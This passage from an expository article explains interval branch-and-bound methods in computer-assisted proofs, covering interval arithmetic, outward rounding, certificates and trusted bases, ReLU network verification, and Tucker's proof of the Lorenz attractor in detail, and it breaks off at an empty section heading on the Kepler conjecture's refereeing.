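# Interval branch-and-bound in computer-assisted proofs, and its lessons for neural network verification

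## Interval arithmetic, subdivision and computer-assisted proof

Interval branch-and-bound is a method for proving a statement about every point of a continuous region with a finite computation. A program cuts the region into small boxes and computes, for each box, a range guaranteed to contain every value the function takes there. Where the range is too wide to settle the question, the program cuts the box again. Tucker (2002) used a method of this kind in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* to prove that the Lorenz equations, a crude 1963 model of the atmosphere, have a strange attractor, which is a set that draws in nearby solutions and on which close neighbours drift apart exponentially fast. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, also depends on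 inequalities that computers checked box by box. Programs that try to prove properties of neural networks now split their problems in much the same way, and as with the mathematical proofs, people need a reason to trust the program's answer.

Rump (2010) credits Teruo Sunaga as the first to develop interval arithmetic. Sunaga's handwritten 1956 master's thesis already contained rounded interval bounds and subdivision, but few people read it. Ramon Moore's 1962 doctoral thesis and 1966 book made the subject known. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, takes Oscar Lanford's 1982 proof as the founding case of computer-assisted proof in analysis. Lanford used interval bounds to prove the existence of a fixed point from Mitchell Feigenbaum's theory of period doubling.

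### Intervals, boxes and enclosures

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, ends included. To add, subtract, multiply or divide two intervals means to collect every result that one number from the first and one from the second can give. The outcome is again an interval, and Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, writes its ends in terms of the ends of the operands:

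- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

With several variables, the region becomes a *box*, the product of one interval for each variable. In the plane, a box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

Replacing each variable in a formula f with an interval, and each ordinary operation with its interval version, gives an *enclosure*, which is an interval that contains every true value of f over the box formed by the variables' intervals. If one box lies inside another, its enclosure also lies inside the other's enclosure. If the upper end of an enclosure is below 5, then f is below 5 on the whole box, but an upper end above 5 is inconclusive because f may still be below 5 everywhere on the box.

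Enclosures are often too wide. Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, give the simple example of x − x for x in [0, 1]. The value is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers from the same interval. This is called the *dependency problem*. Simplifying x − x to 0 avoids it, but x − arctan x has no such simplification, and its enclosure on [0, 1] is [−π/4, 1] although its true values stay between 0 and about 0.21. Rump points out that arithmetic on arbitrary sets of numbers loses the same information, so the problem is not specific to intervals. If each variable occurs only once in the formula, the enclosure is exact, apart from rounding.

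Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate a function's range. Rump evaluates sinh(2x²/√(cosh x) − x) − arctan(4x + 1) + 1 over [0, 4]. The true maximum is about 6.72, but the upper end of the enclosure is about 3.9 × 10¹³. The argument of sinh never exceeds 2.68, but interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of x as independent and so bounds the argument by 32, and sinh grows exponentially. Subdividing the interval reduces the overestimate. With ten levels of bisection, and a shortcut for pieces on which the function only rises or only falls, Rump lowers the upper end to 6.8280 using 159 function evaluations. Tucker states the general rule that if no part of the formula has unbounded slope, the excess width shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the widest piece.

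### A proof with eight leaves

One small inequality shows the whole method at work. The claim is that x(1 − x) < 0.3 for every x in [0, 1]. Calculus puts the maximum at 1/4, where x = 1/2, so the claim is true with 0.05 to spare. For a box [a, b] inside [0, 1], interval evaluation gives

[a, b] × (1 − [a, b]) = [a, b] × [1 − b, 1 − a] = [a(1 − b), b(1 − a)],

and the test is whether b(1 − a) lies below 0.3. These are the results for the starting box and everything to the left of 1/2:

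| Box | Upper end b(1 − a) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | fails, cut |
| [0, 1/2] | 0.5 | fails, cut |
| [0, 1/4] | 0.25 | passes |
| [1/4, 1/2] | 0.375 | fails, cut |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 0.28125 | passes |
| [3/8, 1/2] | 0.3125 | fails, cut |
| [3/8, 7/16] | 0.2734375 | passes |
| [7/16, 1/2] | 0.28125 | passes |

The right half behaves the same way, since exchanging x and 1 − x changes nothing.

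The *subdivision tree* records these cuts. Its root is [0, 1], and the two halves are the root's children. Cutting [0, 1/2] gives [0, 1/4], which passes, and [1/4, 1/2], which fails. Cutting [1/4, 1/2] gives [1/4, 3/8], which passes, and [3/8, 1/2], which fails. Cutting [3/8, 1/2] gives two boxes of width 1/16, and both pass. The other side of the tree is the mirror image. The leaves of the tree are the uncut boxes: two of width 1/4, two of width 1/8 and four of width 1/16. Together they cover [0, 1], and the inequality holds on each of them, so it holds on [0, 1].

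The smaller the margin, the deeper the tree must go. On a box of width w with one end at 1/2, the enclosure has upper end 1/4 + w/2, so proving a bound of 0.3 requires w below 0.1, which halving first reaches at 1/16. A bound of 0.26 would require 1/64. The statement x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25 is also true, but no finite number of cuts proves it this way, because the enclosures on boxes that touch 1/2 always exceed 0.25. Solovyev and Hales therefore assume a strict inequality when they argue that repeated halving must end. If f is continuous and below the bound on the whole closed box, and enclosures become arbitrarily good on small boxes, then finitely many boxes suffice.

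Rewriting the formula can make subdivision unnecessary. In the form 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², the function contains x only once, and a single evaluation on [0, 1] gives exactly [0, 1/4]. However, Rump knows of no general method for finding such forms, and subdivision requires much more computation as variables are added. Cutting each side of a six-dimensional box into sixteen equal parts produces 16⁶ pieces, almost 17 million. Many of the Kepler inequalities have six variables, and the programs for them subdivide only where necessary and use Taylor bounds, which use derivatives to tighten the enclosures.

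### Outward rounding

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so it must round the results of most operations. It usually rounds to the nearest number it can represent, and breaks ties by choosing the one whose last digit is even. For example, if a machine keeps one decimal digit, a program might test the false claim that x(1 − x) < 0.24 at the point x = 0.5. The product 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 lies halfway between 0.2 and 0.3, so the tie rule rounds it to 0.2, which is less than 0.24, and the false claim passes. If the machine instead rounds upper bounds upward, it gets 0.3 and the test correctly fails.

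*Outward rounding* means rounding lower ends down and upper ends up in every operation, so that an enclosure stays valid in machine arithmetic. In Rump's example with three decimal digits, the product [2.31, 2.33] × [3.74, 3.76] is exactly [8.6394, 8.7608], and outward rounding widens it to [8.63, 8.77]. This extra width can prevent a proof. A one-digit machine cannot prove the true claim x(1 − x) < 0.3, because the value at x = 0.5 is 0.25, which rounds up to 0.3. It would need a second digit. Outward rounding is practical because almost all processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of each basic operation and lets a program choose the direction of rounding.

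Computing with more digits does not prove a result correct without an enclosure of the true value. In the 1980s Rump constructed an expression in two variables that an IBM mainframe evaluated to 1.1726… with 8, 17 and 34 decimal digits, although the true value is −0.8274….

Beyond the basic operations, library functions and constants can introduce errors. Rump believes that current libraries for functions such as the sine are accurate to the second-to-last bit, but nobody has proved it, so a rigorous program cannot use them as they are. The number 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so a program that first stores the nearest machine number and then builds an interval from that value alone gets an interval that does not contain 0.1. In the eight-leaf proof, the ends of the boxes are exact binary fractions, but the bound 0.3 is not, so a careful program replaces it with a machine number no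 larger than 0.3.

### Minimising, proving a bound, following a flow

In optimisation, branch-and-bound searches for the smallest value of a function. Kearfott (2010) describes the standard scheme in *Interval Computations, Rigor and Non-Rigor in Deterministic Continuous Global Optimization*. The program keeps an upper bound on the minimum, called the incumbent, which is usually the value at the best point found so far. It computes a lower bound on each piece of the region and discards the piece if this bound exceeds the incumbent.

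Proving an inequality requires less than finding a global minimum. Kearfott gives the example of a mathematician who has reduced a theorem to showing that some function is at least 1 everywhere. A rigorous lower bound of 1 is then enough, and the location of the minimum does not matter. The program compares its bounds with the fixed number 1 instead of with an incumbent. It therefore does not have to prove that an approximately computed point satisfies the constraints exactly, which Kearfott finds the hardest step to make rigorous. Neumaier's *Complete search for constrained global optimization* illustrates the difference with the problem of whether 13 balls of radius r can touch one ball of radius R. They cannot when R = r, and proving this does not require finding the smallest R for which they can, which is about 1.09r.

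A third task is to follow the flow of a differential equation, which means enclosing every point that the solutions can reach from a box of starting points. In his Lorenz proof, Tucker carries a rectangle forward, encloses its image in a new rectangle, and splits the new rectangle if it has grown too large. This process does not minimize anything. The growth is hard to avoid, partly because the boxes stay parallel to the axes. A square turned by 45 degrees fits only into an upright square √2 times as wide, and the excess builds up from step to step. Rump calls this the wrapping effect.

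Rychlik prints a complete program of this kind. It repeatedly applies a map of the plane, which is one step of a standard approximation method for differential equations. It aims to show that points near (1, 1) end up in a cycle of four points, although the equation itself has a stable equilibrium at the origin. The program starts with the square whose sides run from 0.78 to 1.22. At each step it applies the map to every box, cuts images wider than 0.1 and removes boxes that have arrived near the cycle. The number of remaining boxes goes from 512 to 1784, 4480, 9752, 7344 and 1344, and reaches zero after the seventh step. But the code removes a box as soon as its left edge and the midpoint of its height come within 1.3 of a point on the cycle, without checking whether the rest of the box is also that close. A box that extends beyond this distance can therefore be removed, so the run does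 not prove the conclusion even if every interval operation is correct.

### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

One defence against such slips is to separate the search from the check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that a program should return a *certificate* with each answer, which a second program, the *checker*, can use to confirm the answer without repeating the search. In the paper's first example, a program decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring certifies "yes", and a closed loop with an odd number of links certifies "no". The user doesn't need to know how the program found the colouring or the loop, or why one of them always exists. If the search program has a bug, the checker may reject its certificate, but a correct checker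 will never accept a false answer.

For the inequality x(1 − x) < 0.3, the subdivision tree can serve as the certificate, and it only has to record the cuts. A checker rebuilds the eight leaves from [0, 1], evaluates each with outward rounding and skips the seven boxes that failed. Solovyev and Hales use such trees, which they call solution certificates, and also omit the boxes because the cuts determine them. The saving in this example is modest, eight evaluations instead of fifteen, but it grows when the search has tried several formulas or cuts before settling on one.

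The *trusted base* of a result is all the software, hardware and unproved assumptions that must be right for the conclusion to hold. For a computer-assisted proof, Rump's list includes the program, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. McConnell and colleagues observe that a formal proof of a program's correctness would, strictly speaking, have to cover that whole stack. A certificate removes the search program from the trusted base, but the checker and everything it runs on remain in it.

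A *proof assistant*, such as HOL Light, Isabelle or Lean, is a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Every theorem must pass through a small core, the *kernel*. A mistake in the code around the kernel can make a proof fail, but it cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. One way to use a proof assistant for numerical work is to prove the inequality itself inside it, as Solovyev and Hales do in HOL Light, where each rounded operation yields a theorem. The other is to prove once that a checker is correct and then run it. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports Isabelle correctness proofs for checkers from the algorithm library LEDA. Both approaches still require trust in the kernel, the hardware and any compiled code that the proof assistant runs for speed.

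### The network verification query

The neural networks considered here are also formulas, though long ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) defines each layer as multiplying its input vector by a weight matrix, adding a fixed vector and applying a simple function to every entry. In a *ReLU network* that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), though the final layer often omits it. Each entry belongs to one neuron, which is active if its z is positive and inactive otherwise.

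A verification query consists of a network N, an input region, here a box, and an output condition of the form f(N(x)) > 0. A *network verifier* tries to prove the condition for all inputs x in the region or to find a counterexample. A common query is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of a given image, a property called local robustness. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false statement, and *complete* if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it settles every query of the kind it handles.

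The dependency problem also arises in neural networks of any size. Let x range over [0, 1], let two neurons compute ReLU(x − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − x), and let the output be their sum. The output equals the distance from x to 1/2, so it never exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic, however, encloses each neuron in [0, 1/2] and the sum in [0, 1], which is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.6. The enclosure is too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together. Splitting the input interval at 1/2 proves the bound, because the first neuron is 0 on the left half and the second is 0 on the right half, so the output is at most 0.5 on both.

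This is *input splitting*, the same operation as in the proof with eight leaves. Many verifiers instead use *activation splitting*, which divides the query into cases by whether a chosen neuron is active or inactive. The two kinds of splitting produce the same halves in the small example, but in a deeper network the inputs that make a given neuron active seldom form a box.

Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which a network has two inputs in [0, 1] and the verifier must decide whether the output plus 2.5 is never negative. The first lower bound is −2.1, which neither proves nor refutes the condition, so the verifier splits on a neuron. Both cases remain open, and it splits each again. Two of the four resulting cases have a bound of 0.4, which proves them. A third has a bound of −0.3 and stays open. The fourth has a bound of −1.4 and contains a counterexample, so the condition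 is false and the search stops. Researchers who work on network verification call this branch-and-bound, but the verifier compares each bound with zero and keeps no incumbent, as in the proofs of inequalities. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on that one input, whereas a verdict that the condition was true would have depended on the bound at every leaf.

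## Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists

### The equations and Smale's question

The model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz describes how three numbers change with time. Their rates of change are

- −σx₁ + σx₂ for x₁
- ρx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ for x₂
- −βx₃ + x₁x₂ for x₃

With the classical values σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28, a simulated solution circles one of two points for a while, then the other, and keeps switching with no evident pattern. Solutions that start very close together soon follow different paths. The equations shrink any volume of starting points by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, so the set that the solutions approach has zero volume. A simulation cannot show that the irregular motion continues forever, because a stable cycle with a long enough period would look the same.

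Nobody could derive the long-term behaviour from the equations, so John Guckenheimer and R. F. Williams studied a *geometric model*, an idealised flow defined to have the properties that simulations suggested. Mathematicians came to understand the model well but did not know whether it described Lorenz's equations. Steven Smale made this question the fourteenth of eighteen problems he posed in 1998 for the coming century. Computer-assisted proofs from the 1990s had already established that the Lorenz equations have chaotic solutions. However, as Tucker points out, those solutions belong to sets that do not attract nearby solutions, so the proofs left open what happens from a typical starting point.

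Tucker proved that the Lorenz equations have a robust strange attractor for the classical values of the coefficients, so the answer to Smale's question is yes. An *attractor* here is a set that draws in all solutions from some neighbourhood and contains a solution that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the set. It is *strange* if solutions from almost any two starting points near it are eventually at least a fixed distance apart. It is *robust* if it survives every sufficiently small change in the coefficients. Tucker also proved that, for almost every starting point near the attractor, the time average of any continuous quantity tends to a value that does not depend on the starting point.

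### From a flow to a map of the plane

Tucker first replaces x₁ and x₂ with combinations of the two, chosen so that each coordinate grows or shrinks almost independently of the others near the origin. His program works entirely in these new coordinates, in which the rates of change are approximately

- 11.8x₁ − 0.29(x₁ + x₂)x₃ for x₁
- −22.8x₂ + 0.29(x₁ + x₂)x₃ for x₂
- −2.67x₃ + (x₁ + x₂)(2.2x₁ − 1.3x₂) for x₃

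Solutions repeatedly cross the plane x₃ = 27, which contains the two points they circle. The *return map* R takes a point of this plane to the point where its solution next crosses the plane from above. Studying R replaces continuous motion in three dimensions with repeated application of a map of the plane. R is undefined on one line, which Tucker calls Γ, because solutions that start there approach the origin and never return to the plane.

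The program has to establish three facts about R:

- There is a *trapping region* N in the plane, which R maps into itself if one leaves out the points of Γ.
- Every point of N has a *cone*, which is a range of directions between two angles, and R carries the cone at each point into the cone at the point's image.
- Small arrows that point along the cones eventually grow exponentially. After n returns their length has increased at least in proportion to λⁿ, for some λ greater than 1.

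An arrow stands for a tiny displacement between two starting points. The partial derivatives of R determine what becomes of it after one return.

A trapping region alone proves only that solutions stay nearby and approach some set, which might be a single stable cycle. *The Lorenz attractor exists* (Tucker, 2013) explains that the cones and the growth rule out a stable cycle, because all displacements shrink near one.

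The growth must also be strong enough for one solution to come close to every point of the set. Repeating R enough times shrinks areas, although it stretches arrows along the cones. Standard theory then provides a family of curves across N along which points move closer together, and treating each curve as a single point reduces R to a map of an interval. That map has a jump at the point corresponding to Γ, and the jump can cut a segment in two. If segments always more than double in length between cuts, the longer piece from each cut is longer than the longer piece from the previous cut, so the pieces keep growing until one covers the whole interval. With less growth, repeated cutting might leave only shorter and shorter pieces, so the program must prove a growth factor above 2.

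All three facts can hold with a margin, unlike x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25, which no finite number of cuts could prove. Tucker calls such conditions "perfect for interval methods". The margin also makes the attractor robust, because the facts still hold when the equations' coefficients change slightly.

### One enclosed step

To enclose R on a small rectangle, the program follows all the solutions that start there until they return to the plane. The *Euler method* moves a point by its velocity times a short time step, as if the velocity stayed constant during the step. Tucker's version first builds a box that contains every solution throughout the step. It then encloses the velocity over the box and multiplies this enclosure by the time step.

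A single number x whose rate of change is −x is enough to show how this works. Let x start anywhere in [1, 2], and take a time step of 0.1. On the box [0.8, 2] the velocity lies in [−2, −0.8], so x falls by at most 0.2 during the step and cannot leave the box. At the end of the step x lies in

[1, 2] + 0.1 × [−2, −0.8] = [0.8, 1.92].

This enclosure is correct, but its width is 1.12, while the true range, about [0.905, 1.810], is narrower than the starting interval. The computed width can never decrease, because the width of a sum of two intervals is the sum of their widths.

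Tucker's remedy is to follow only the endpoints of the starting interval. If x starts at 1, it stays in [0.9, 1] and finishes in [0.9, 0.91]. If it starts at 2, it stays in [1.8, 2] and finishes in [1.8, 1.82]. Solutions cannot overtake each other, so every solution that starts between 1 and 2 finishes in [0.9, 1.82]. This enclosure shows the contraction because its width is 0.92, down from 1.

For a rectangle, the program follows the four corners in this way. The corners give the extreme values only if certain partial derivatives keep the same sign over the whole rectangle. They usually do, but the program has to confirm this at every step. Where a derivative might be zero, the program follows a whole edge instead of a corner, which gives a wider result.

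Tucker measures his steps by distance instead of time. The program moves a rectangle from one plane to a nearby parallel plane, and it chooses planes perpendicular to the axis along which the solutions move fastest. At (4.90, 2.84, 27), for example, close to where the computation begins, the velocity is about (−2.3, −4.5, −17.4), so the next plane lies just below x₃ = 27. A downward step has four parts:

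1. The program stretches the rectangle sideways and extends it down to the next plane, which gives a box.
2. It encloses the velocity over the box and works out how long every solution is sure to stay between the box's sides.
3. It works out how far down every solution is sure to travel in that time. If this is less than the planned distance, it moves the next plane closer.
4. It divides the distance by the enclosure of the downward speed. The result is an interval of crossing times, which it uses in the Euler step.

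When the solutions turn, the program switches to planes perpendicular to another axis. It also encloses the partial derivatives at each step. It uses these to compute how the cone turns and the smallest factor by which arrows in the cone have grown.

### The wrapping effect and cutting along the flow

Every step produces an upright rectangle, even though the flow has usually turned and sheared the true image, so the wrapping effect builds up quickly. Twenty turns of 45 degrees would make a square about a thousand times wider. In the Lorenz equations, the effect also hides the contraction. The flow stretches a set in one direction and flattens it in another, but an upright rectangle around the long, thin, slanted image is long in both directions. The computed set therefore grows in every direction while the true set gets thinner, and the program cannot prove that a region traps its solutions.

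To limit this overestimation, Tucker's program checks whether any side of a rectangle exceeds a set size, max_size. If one does, the program bisects that side and follows the two pieces separately. If the true image is a segment of length 1 at 45 degrees, one upright box around it has sides of 0.71 and contains points up to 0.5 away from the segment. A hundred boxes in a row along the segment have sides of 0.0071 and contain no points more than 0.005 away from it. The excess then depends on the size of the pieces rather than the length of the whole image.

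Tucker applies the rule all along the flow, because pieces cut only at the start would grow too large on the way. The flow draws each piece towards the attractor, so the pieces from one rectangle end up side by side along the stretched direction and on top of each other across it. Their union is a thin strip, even if no single piece has become narrower. The overlaps add computing time but do not affect the proof, since only the union has to contain the true image. The rule works without knowing in advance where the flow stretches or in which direction.

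Small pieces also give tighter bounds on the velocity. Tucker encloses the velocity with a formula that uses its derivatives. The excess width of this enclosure shrinks with the square of the piece's width, so halving a piece's width reduces the excess to about a quarter.

The cutting must also end. Away from the points where the velocity is zero, solutions return within a bounded time and stretch by a bounded amount, so finitely many pieces are enough. Tucker adds that with extremely coarse machine numbers, rounding might widen the rectangles more than the flow does. Then only the program's finishing would show that finitely many cuts had been enough.

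### Growing the trapping region

The program does not begin with a complete trapping region and then test it. It begins with one small square and adds others as they become necessary. Tucker lays a grid over the plane and describes each square by three whole numbers ⟨u, v, P⟩, which stand for

[(u − 1)/2ᴾ, (u + 1)/2ᴾ] × [(v − 1)/2ᴾ, (v + 1)/2ᴾ].

He sets P = 8 and allows only odd u and v, so that neighbouring squares share an edge but do not overlap. The first square, or seed, is ⟨1255, 727, 8⟩. Its first side runs from 1254/256 to 1256/256 and its second from 726/256 to 728/256, which gives

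[4.8984375, 4.90625] × [2.8359375, 2.84375].

This is a square with sides of 1/128 in the plane x₃ = 27, and its corners are exact binary fractions. The seed's cone contains the directions between 0 and 10 degrees from the x₁ axis.

The program computes the seed's return, which consists of many small overlapping rectangles, and adds every grid square they touch to its list. It repeats this for each new square until the returns touch only squares already on the list.

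The same procedure works in one dimension, with intervals of length 1 in place of squares. Let the map send x to x/2 + 0.7, and let the seed be [5, 6]. The seed's image is [3.2, 3.7], which adds [3, 4] to the list. The image of [3, 4] is [2.2, 2.7], which adds [2, 3]. The image of [2, 3] is [1.7, 2.2], which adds [1, 2]. The image of [1, 2] is [1.2, 1.7], which adds nothing. The map sends each of the four intervals into their union, so the union is a trapping region.

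The result is correct whatever the seed, because a list that has stopped growing is always a trapping region. A badly chosen seed may make the list longer or keep it growing forever. Tucker's method adds every square that a return touches to the list, so it also avoids the error in the program that Rychlik prints, which discards boxes that have only partly arrived.

If a return touches a square on the list but brings a cone that does not fit inside that square's cone, the program widens the square's cone. If it has already computed the square's return, it recomputes that return with the wider cone. To avoid a long series of small corrections, it makes cones wider than necessary. It gives each new square a cone 1.5 times as wide as the one that arrived, and at least 5 degrees wide.

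The list stopped growing at 7,260 squares, which form one of the two branches of the trapping region. Changing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the Lorenz equations the same, so applying the same sign change to the squares gives the other branch without further computation. The 14,520 squares have a total area of about 0.89. Anyone with the final squares and cones could check them by computing one return for each square in one branch, without rebuilding the list.

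### Regions where every arrow shrinks

In the geometric model, arrows in the cones grow at every return. Tucker expected the same of the real equations, but the computation found parts of N where they shrink. The program could guarantee only that arrows keep at least 0.68 of their length at the right-hand end of the upper branch and 0.119 at the left-hand end. The 0.68 is partly an effect of wide enclosures, and Tucker writes that more accurate computation brings it close to 1. The 0.119 hardly improves with accuracy, because the attractor there runs almost parallel to the direction in which R contracts most strongly.

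Tucker therefore proves growth over several returns. A solution that reaches one of the strongly contracting ends has just passed close to the origin, where the flow can stretch arrows by an arbitrarily large factor. This earlier stretching has to outweigh the later shrinking. If one return multiplies an arrow's length by 0.119, the other returns must together stretch it about seventeenfold for the product to exceed 2.

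A second program checks that they do, using the growth factors from the first. Tucker chooses a set F around Γ. F consists of the squares in the upper branch with x₁ between −1/2 and 2, and their mirror images. The program follows solutions from the moment they leave F until they are back in it. For each return along the way, it takes the smallest growth factor among all the squares where the solutions might be, and it multiplies these factors together.

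The smallest product was 2.7914, and no solution stayed outside F for more than 30 returns. For solutions that never leave F, the smallest factor was 1.7526 per return, more than the √2 that Tucker requires there. One can therefore divide the path of any solution into pieces of at most 31 returns so that arrows grow by a factor of more than 2.79 in every piece except perhaps the first. This run took a couple of minutes on a computer that Tucker describes as very slow.

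A growth of 2.79 in 31 returns is an average factor of about 1.033 per return. The paper gives 1.033 as a lower bound for the average logarithm of the growth. This bound should be about 0.033, but the proof only requires it to be positive. The near-parallel directions are a more serious limit on the method. If ρ is slightly larger, the attractor appears to become tangent to the contracting direction, and Tucker sees no hope of proving a robust attractor in that case.

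### Why the numerical steps stop near the origin

The velocity falls to zero at the origin, and solutions that start close to Γ spend a long time near it. Suppose a solution enters a cube around the origin through the top, and let r be half the cube's side length. If the equations were linear there, the solution would leave the cube after about (1/11.8) × ln(r/|x₁|), where x₁ is its first coordinate on entry. For r = 0.1, this time is about 0.2 if x₁ is 0.01 and about 1 if x₁ is a millionth, and it grows without limit as x₁ approaches 0. A square that Γ crosses contains points whose solutions take arbitrarily long to leave the cube, so no finite number of steps can bring the whole square back to the plane.

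Tucker's program therefore stops stepping when a rectangle lies completely within the top of the cube with r = 0.1. It uses a formula to find where the solutions leave the cube and then resumes the steps from there. For a linear flow, a solution that enters at (x₁, x₂, r) with x₁ > 0 leaves at

(r, x₂(x₁/r)^1.93, r(x₁/r)^0.225).

A trajectory that enters the cube at (0.01, 0.05, 0.1), for example, leaves at about (0.1, 0.0006, 0.06). If x₁ is negative on entry, the trajectory leaves on the opposite side. Tucker's program cuts any rectangle that contains points with x₁ = 0 at those points, and the two parts leave the cube in opposite directions.

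The Lorenz flow is only approximately linear near the origin. One could try to remove all the nonlinear terms with a power-series change of coordinates. Computing each coefficient then requires dividing by a number of the form n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + n₃λ₃ − λᵢ. Here λ₁ ≈ 11.83, λ₂ ≈ −22.83 and λ₃ = −8/3 are the growth rates along the three axes, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are whole numbers. The method fails if any divisor is zero. Arbitrarily small changes in the growth rates can produce a zero divisor, so a proof of this kind could not show that the attractor is robust.

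Tucker removes only some of the nonlinear terms, which gives a *normal form* of the equations. Every remaining nonlinear term contains x₁ to at least the tenth power and x₂ and x₃ to a combined power of at least ten. These terms are so small near the origin that, even in a cube with r = 1/4, they change the growth rates of x₁ and x₃ by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

This part of the proof is mostly pen-and-paper analysis, but it also uses two interval programs. One computes 19,386 divisors and proves that none is zero. The smallest in absolute value is λ₁ + 13λ₃ − λ₂, which is about 34.6554 − 34.6667, or −0.011. Dividing by it makes a coefficient about ninety times larger. If Tucker had assumed that all the early divisors were this small, he could have proved convergence of the series only in a very small region. The other program therefore computes the first 186,576 coefficients explicitly, and an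 induction argument bounds all the later ones.

Changing to the new coordinates and back widens the enclosures. The program adds 0.005 to the rectangle on every side on the way in and about 0.0056 on the way out. The cones lose about 20 per cent of their precision on entry and 27 per cent on exit. The proof still works because the cones are already very narrow when they reach the cube.

Inside the cube, the program uses the linear formula without a separate allowance for the remaining terms. Tucker argues that the widening already covers their effect. His figures support this for entry into the cube. His listed coefficients give a distortion of at most about 0.0044, so an allowance of 0.005 leaves a margin of about 0.0006, far larger than errors of order 10⁻¹⁹.

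Immler (2018) reports in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* that the analysis near the origin takes up more than half of Tucker's doctoral thesis. Tucker said in 2013 that he was still not sure why this point was such a problem.

### Rounding, published code and bugs

Tucker wrote his programs in C++ and used PROFIL/BIAS, a library by Olaf Knüppel that provides interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The programs ran on twenty Sun workstations, which exchanged data through a common text file. A number written with too few decimal digits could become a different machine number when a program read it back, so the programs wrote 17 digits, which are enough to recover each number exactly under the IEEE standard. The computation took about 100 hours. Immler later ran the same program on a single newer computer in a little over 30 hours of processor time.

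Outward rounding does not protect a proof from a wrong formula or a missing case. By Immler's count, Tucker's differential equation solver, RODES, has 3,800 lines of code and PROFIL/BIAS has 8,852. The proof relies on all of this code. Checking the algorithms in the paper does not fully check the code, because Tucker optimised the programs and says they differ slightly from his description. He also entered the constants from the analysis near the origin by hand.

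The journal published the source code and the initial data with the paper. On his web page, Tucker also provides the output of the run used for the proof. He acknowledges there that a program as large as RODES is difficult to verify, and he offers a smaller program as a sanity check. The smaller program fills every rectangle with many points, follows each one to its return with the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, without intervals, and computes the partial derivatives of the return map. A user can then compare where the points land with the returns that RODES computed, and the derivatives with its cones and growth factors.

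If a point landed clearly outside the computed return, at least one of the two programs must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because points between the sampled ones might still land outside and the Runge–Kutta results contain errors nobody has bounded. The comparison is most likely to catch large mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a formula, unless Tucker made the same mistake in both programs.

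Immler reports that Tucker discovered and fixed some bugs in his programs. He does not describe the bugs or say whether they affected the trapping region, the cones or the growth factors. Errors got into the code despite the interval arithmetic, and Immler gives this as a reason for repeating the numerical part with a formally verified solver. The thesis *A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems* reports an independent computation of the same type of data. Tucker said in 2013 that he would like to redo the proof with up-to-date software, and that it should then be quite short and fast.

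## Checks by referees and by rewritten programs

Journals appoint referees to read a proof for errors before publication. If the proof depends on a program, someone can also write a second program for the same task and compare the results. The proof of the Kepler conjecture went through both checks. For the Lorenz attractor, a later thesis recomputed Tucker's data with different numerical methods.

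### The 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture

In August 1998, Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales announced a proof that no packing of equal balls has a density greater than π/√18, or about 0.74048 (Hales, 1998, *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture*). The grocers' pyramid reaches this density.

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the proof first reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours. It gives every ball a share of the surrounding space and shows that no ball can fill too much of its share. The obvious rule, which gives each ball the points closer to its centre than to any other centre, fails because the share can be a regular dodecahedron. The ball then fills about 75.5 per cent of its share, more than the conjecture allows. Ferguson and Hales therefore divided space by more complicated rules, which they needed a 49-page paper to state. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias,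 who edited *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), writes that they accepted an inelegant definition because it reduced the computation.

The rest of the proof depends on three bodies of computation, which Hales, Harrison and colleagues describe in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*:

- Interval programs proved about a thousand inequalities, most of them in at most six variables. Six is the number of edge lengths that determine a tetrahedron with its corners at the centres of four balls.
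- A Java program listed every pattern that the neighbours of a ball could form in a counterexample. It represented each pattern as a *graph*, which is a set of points joined by lines. The list contained 5,128 graphs.
- About 100,000 *linear programs* ruled these patterns out. Each one collects linear conditions that a counterexample would have to satisfy and shows that no numbers satisfy them all.

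In one of the inequalities, a function built from square roots and arctangents is at most about 0.0554 when all six edge lengths lie between 2 and 2.51. Equality holds when every edge has length 2, so cutting boxes alone cannot prove the inequality, just as it cannot prove x(1 − x) ≤ 0.25. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) explains that the programs also looked for partial derivatives with a fixed sign. If a function can only fall as one edge gets longer, its maximum over a box lies on the face where that edge is shortest, which removes one variable. If this works for all six edges, only one corner remains, and one can calculate the value there exactly.

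### What the referees checked

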